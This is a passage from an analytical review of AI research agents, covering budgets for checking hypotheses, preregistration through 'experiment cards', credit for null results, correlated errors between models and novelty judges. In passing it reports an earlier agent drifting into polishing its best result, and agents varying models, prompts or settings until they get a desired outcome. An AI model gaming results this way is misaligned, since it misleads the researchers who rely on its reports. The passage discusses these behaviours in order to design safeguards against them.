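| Risky, checked | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Safe, checked | 0.32 | 0.0125 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Safe, unchecked | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Risky, unchecked | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When checks take few resources, risky hypotheses are the best choice if the agent checks them and the worst if it does not. When a check takes as many resources as 30 studies, the best policy is to test safe hypotheses and publish without checking. This becomes the best policy at about 23 studies. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly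 informative. An agent should therefore probably choose risky hypotheses more often in mathematics than in biomedicine.

The example always gives the whole budget to the policy with the highest score, so it does not recommend a mix. It leaves out the reasons for one. Good questions of any one kind run out, and the inputs are guesses. If the risky prior were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the top score would fall from 0.42 to 0.16, below that of safe hypotheses with checks, and no AI judge has been shown to distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% one. The example also gives no value to a convincing null result or to lessons from a failure that the next study could use. Its value of 15 assumes an answer to Khosrowi's question of what is worth knowing.

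*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* points out that projects in a portfolio can also fail together if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, even when each looks sensible on its own. It proposes reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn that assumption. Ranking projects individually would tend to cut these experiments.

There is a little evidence that flexible budgeting helps. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an agent that adjusted its exploration to its remaining budget did better overall than versions with fixed exploration policies. This result supports changing the mix as a project goes on, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of value or probability.

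### Rules for running the agents

Whichever answer an operator prefers, some practical rules could make the results more trustworthy. One is to record predictions before the run. Before every experiment, Zhang and colleagues' agents fill in an "experiment card" with why they are running it, what they expect, and what result would prove them wrong. They cannot change these entries once the experiment is running, and they add the outcome and their interpretation afterwards.

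Agents rejected their own hypotheses in 20 of 27 completed experiments in the run with kkanbu and 19 of 27 in the run without it. One card recorded a 2.6-point improvement as a failure because the predicted improvement was 3 points. An earlier version of the system had drifted into polishing its best result, which neither of these runs did. But both runs used the card, and the new system differed from the old one in other ways, so the study cannot show how much the card contributed.

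The rest of the case for preregistration is mostly argument, but the argument is good. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) concerns studies in which AI agents are the participants, and lists choices that researchers can vary until they get the result they want, including the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. A research agent can vary the same things. In the illustrative example, if flexible analysis raised the false positive rate to 0.2, both unchecked policies would do more harm than good (−0.6 for safe hypotheses and −1.3 for risky ones). Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry to which agents would automatically send each hypothesis before testing it. This would take one software call, so it seems worth trying even without strong evidence.

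Equal credit for null results has some observational support. Agents in the 936-agent society reported and cited null results freely under such a rule, but there was no comparable society without it. The evidence that failures are useful is stronger. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on chemists' unpublished failed attempts outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Bao and colleagues' simulation suggests that reporting null results matters most for small effects. Hiding null results can badly exaggerate a small effect, but it changes little for a large one because studies of large effects rarely come out null. To avoid rewarding weak studies, an operator could limit the credit to studies with enough statistical power to detect an effect worth knowing about.

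Evidence that different companies' models propose similar hypotheses weakens the case for building checkers on different models. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to propose ten hypotheses each for extending 102 papers in materials science and biology. On a scale where 1 means identical, the materials hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Ten answers from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten answers from ten models contained only 3.6. The biology results were similar.

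This experiment measured ideas, and two models that propose the same hypothesis may still make different mistakes when they check it. In the illustrative example, the score for risky, checked hypotheses would fall from 0.42 to 0.21 if the checker shared the fault behind half of the false positives. Nobody seems to have measured how often models' mistakes differ, so for now a checker with different data or methods as well as a different model is a safer choice. Danchev and colleagues' findings on drug-gene claims also support this.

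The proposal to score novelty separately from soundness also rests mainly on argument. Bao and colleagues' reward model was no less accurate on novelty, feasibility or probability when trained on all three together, which they take as a sign that scientists judge the three qualities separately. Improving one score can also lower another. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* cites an experiment in which additional training made a model's hypotheses more feasible but less novel, according to an AI judge. No study has compared the research that agents produce under separate scores with what they produce under a combined score.

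Separate scores for novelty and soundness are only as reliable as the judge that assigns them. Bao and colleagues tested several automatic novelty measures, including unusual word sequences and distance in meaning from other text, and all of them did about as well as guessing at picking the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel. Adding the scores together also undoes the separation, since an idea with 9 for novelty and 2 for soundness then beats one with 5 for each. It would be safer to let novelty affect only the order in which agents test ideas, as ScientistTwo does, and to let soundness alone decide what they report.
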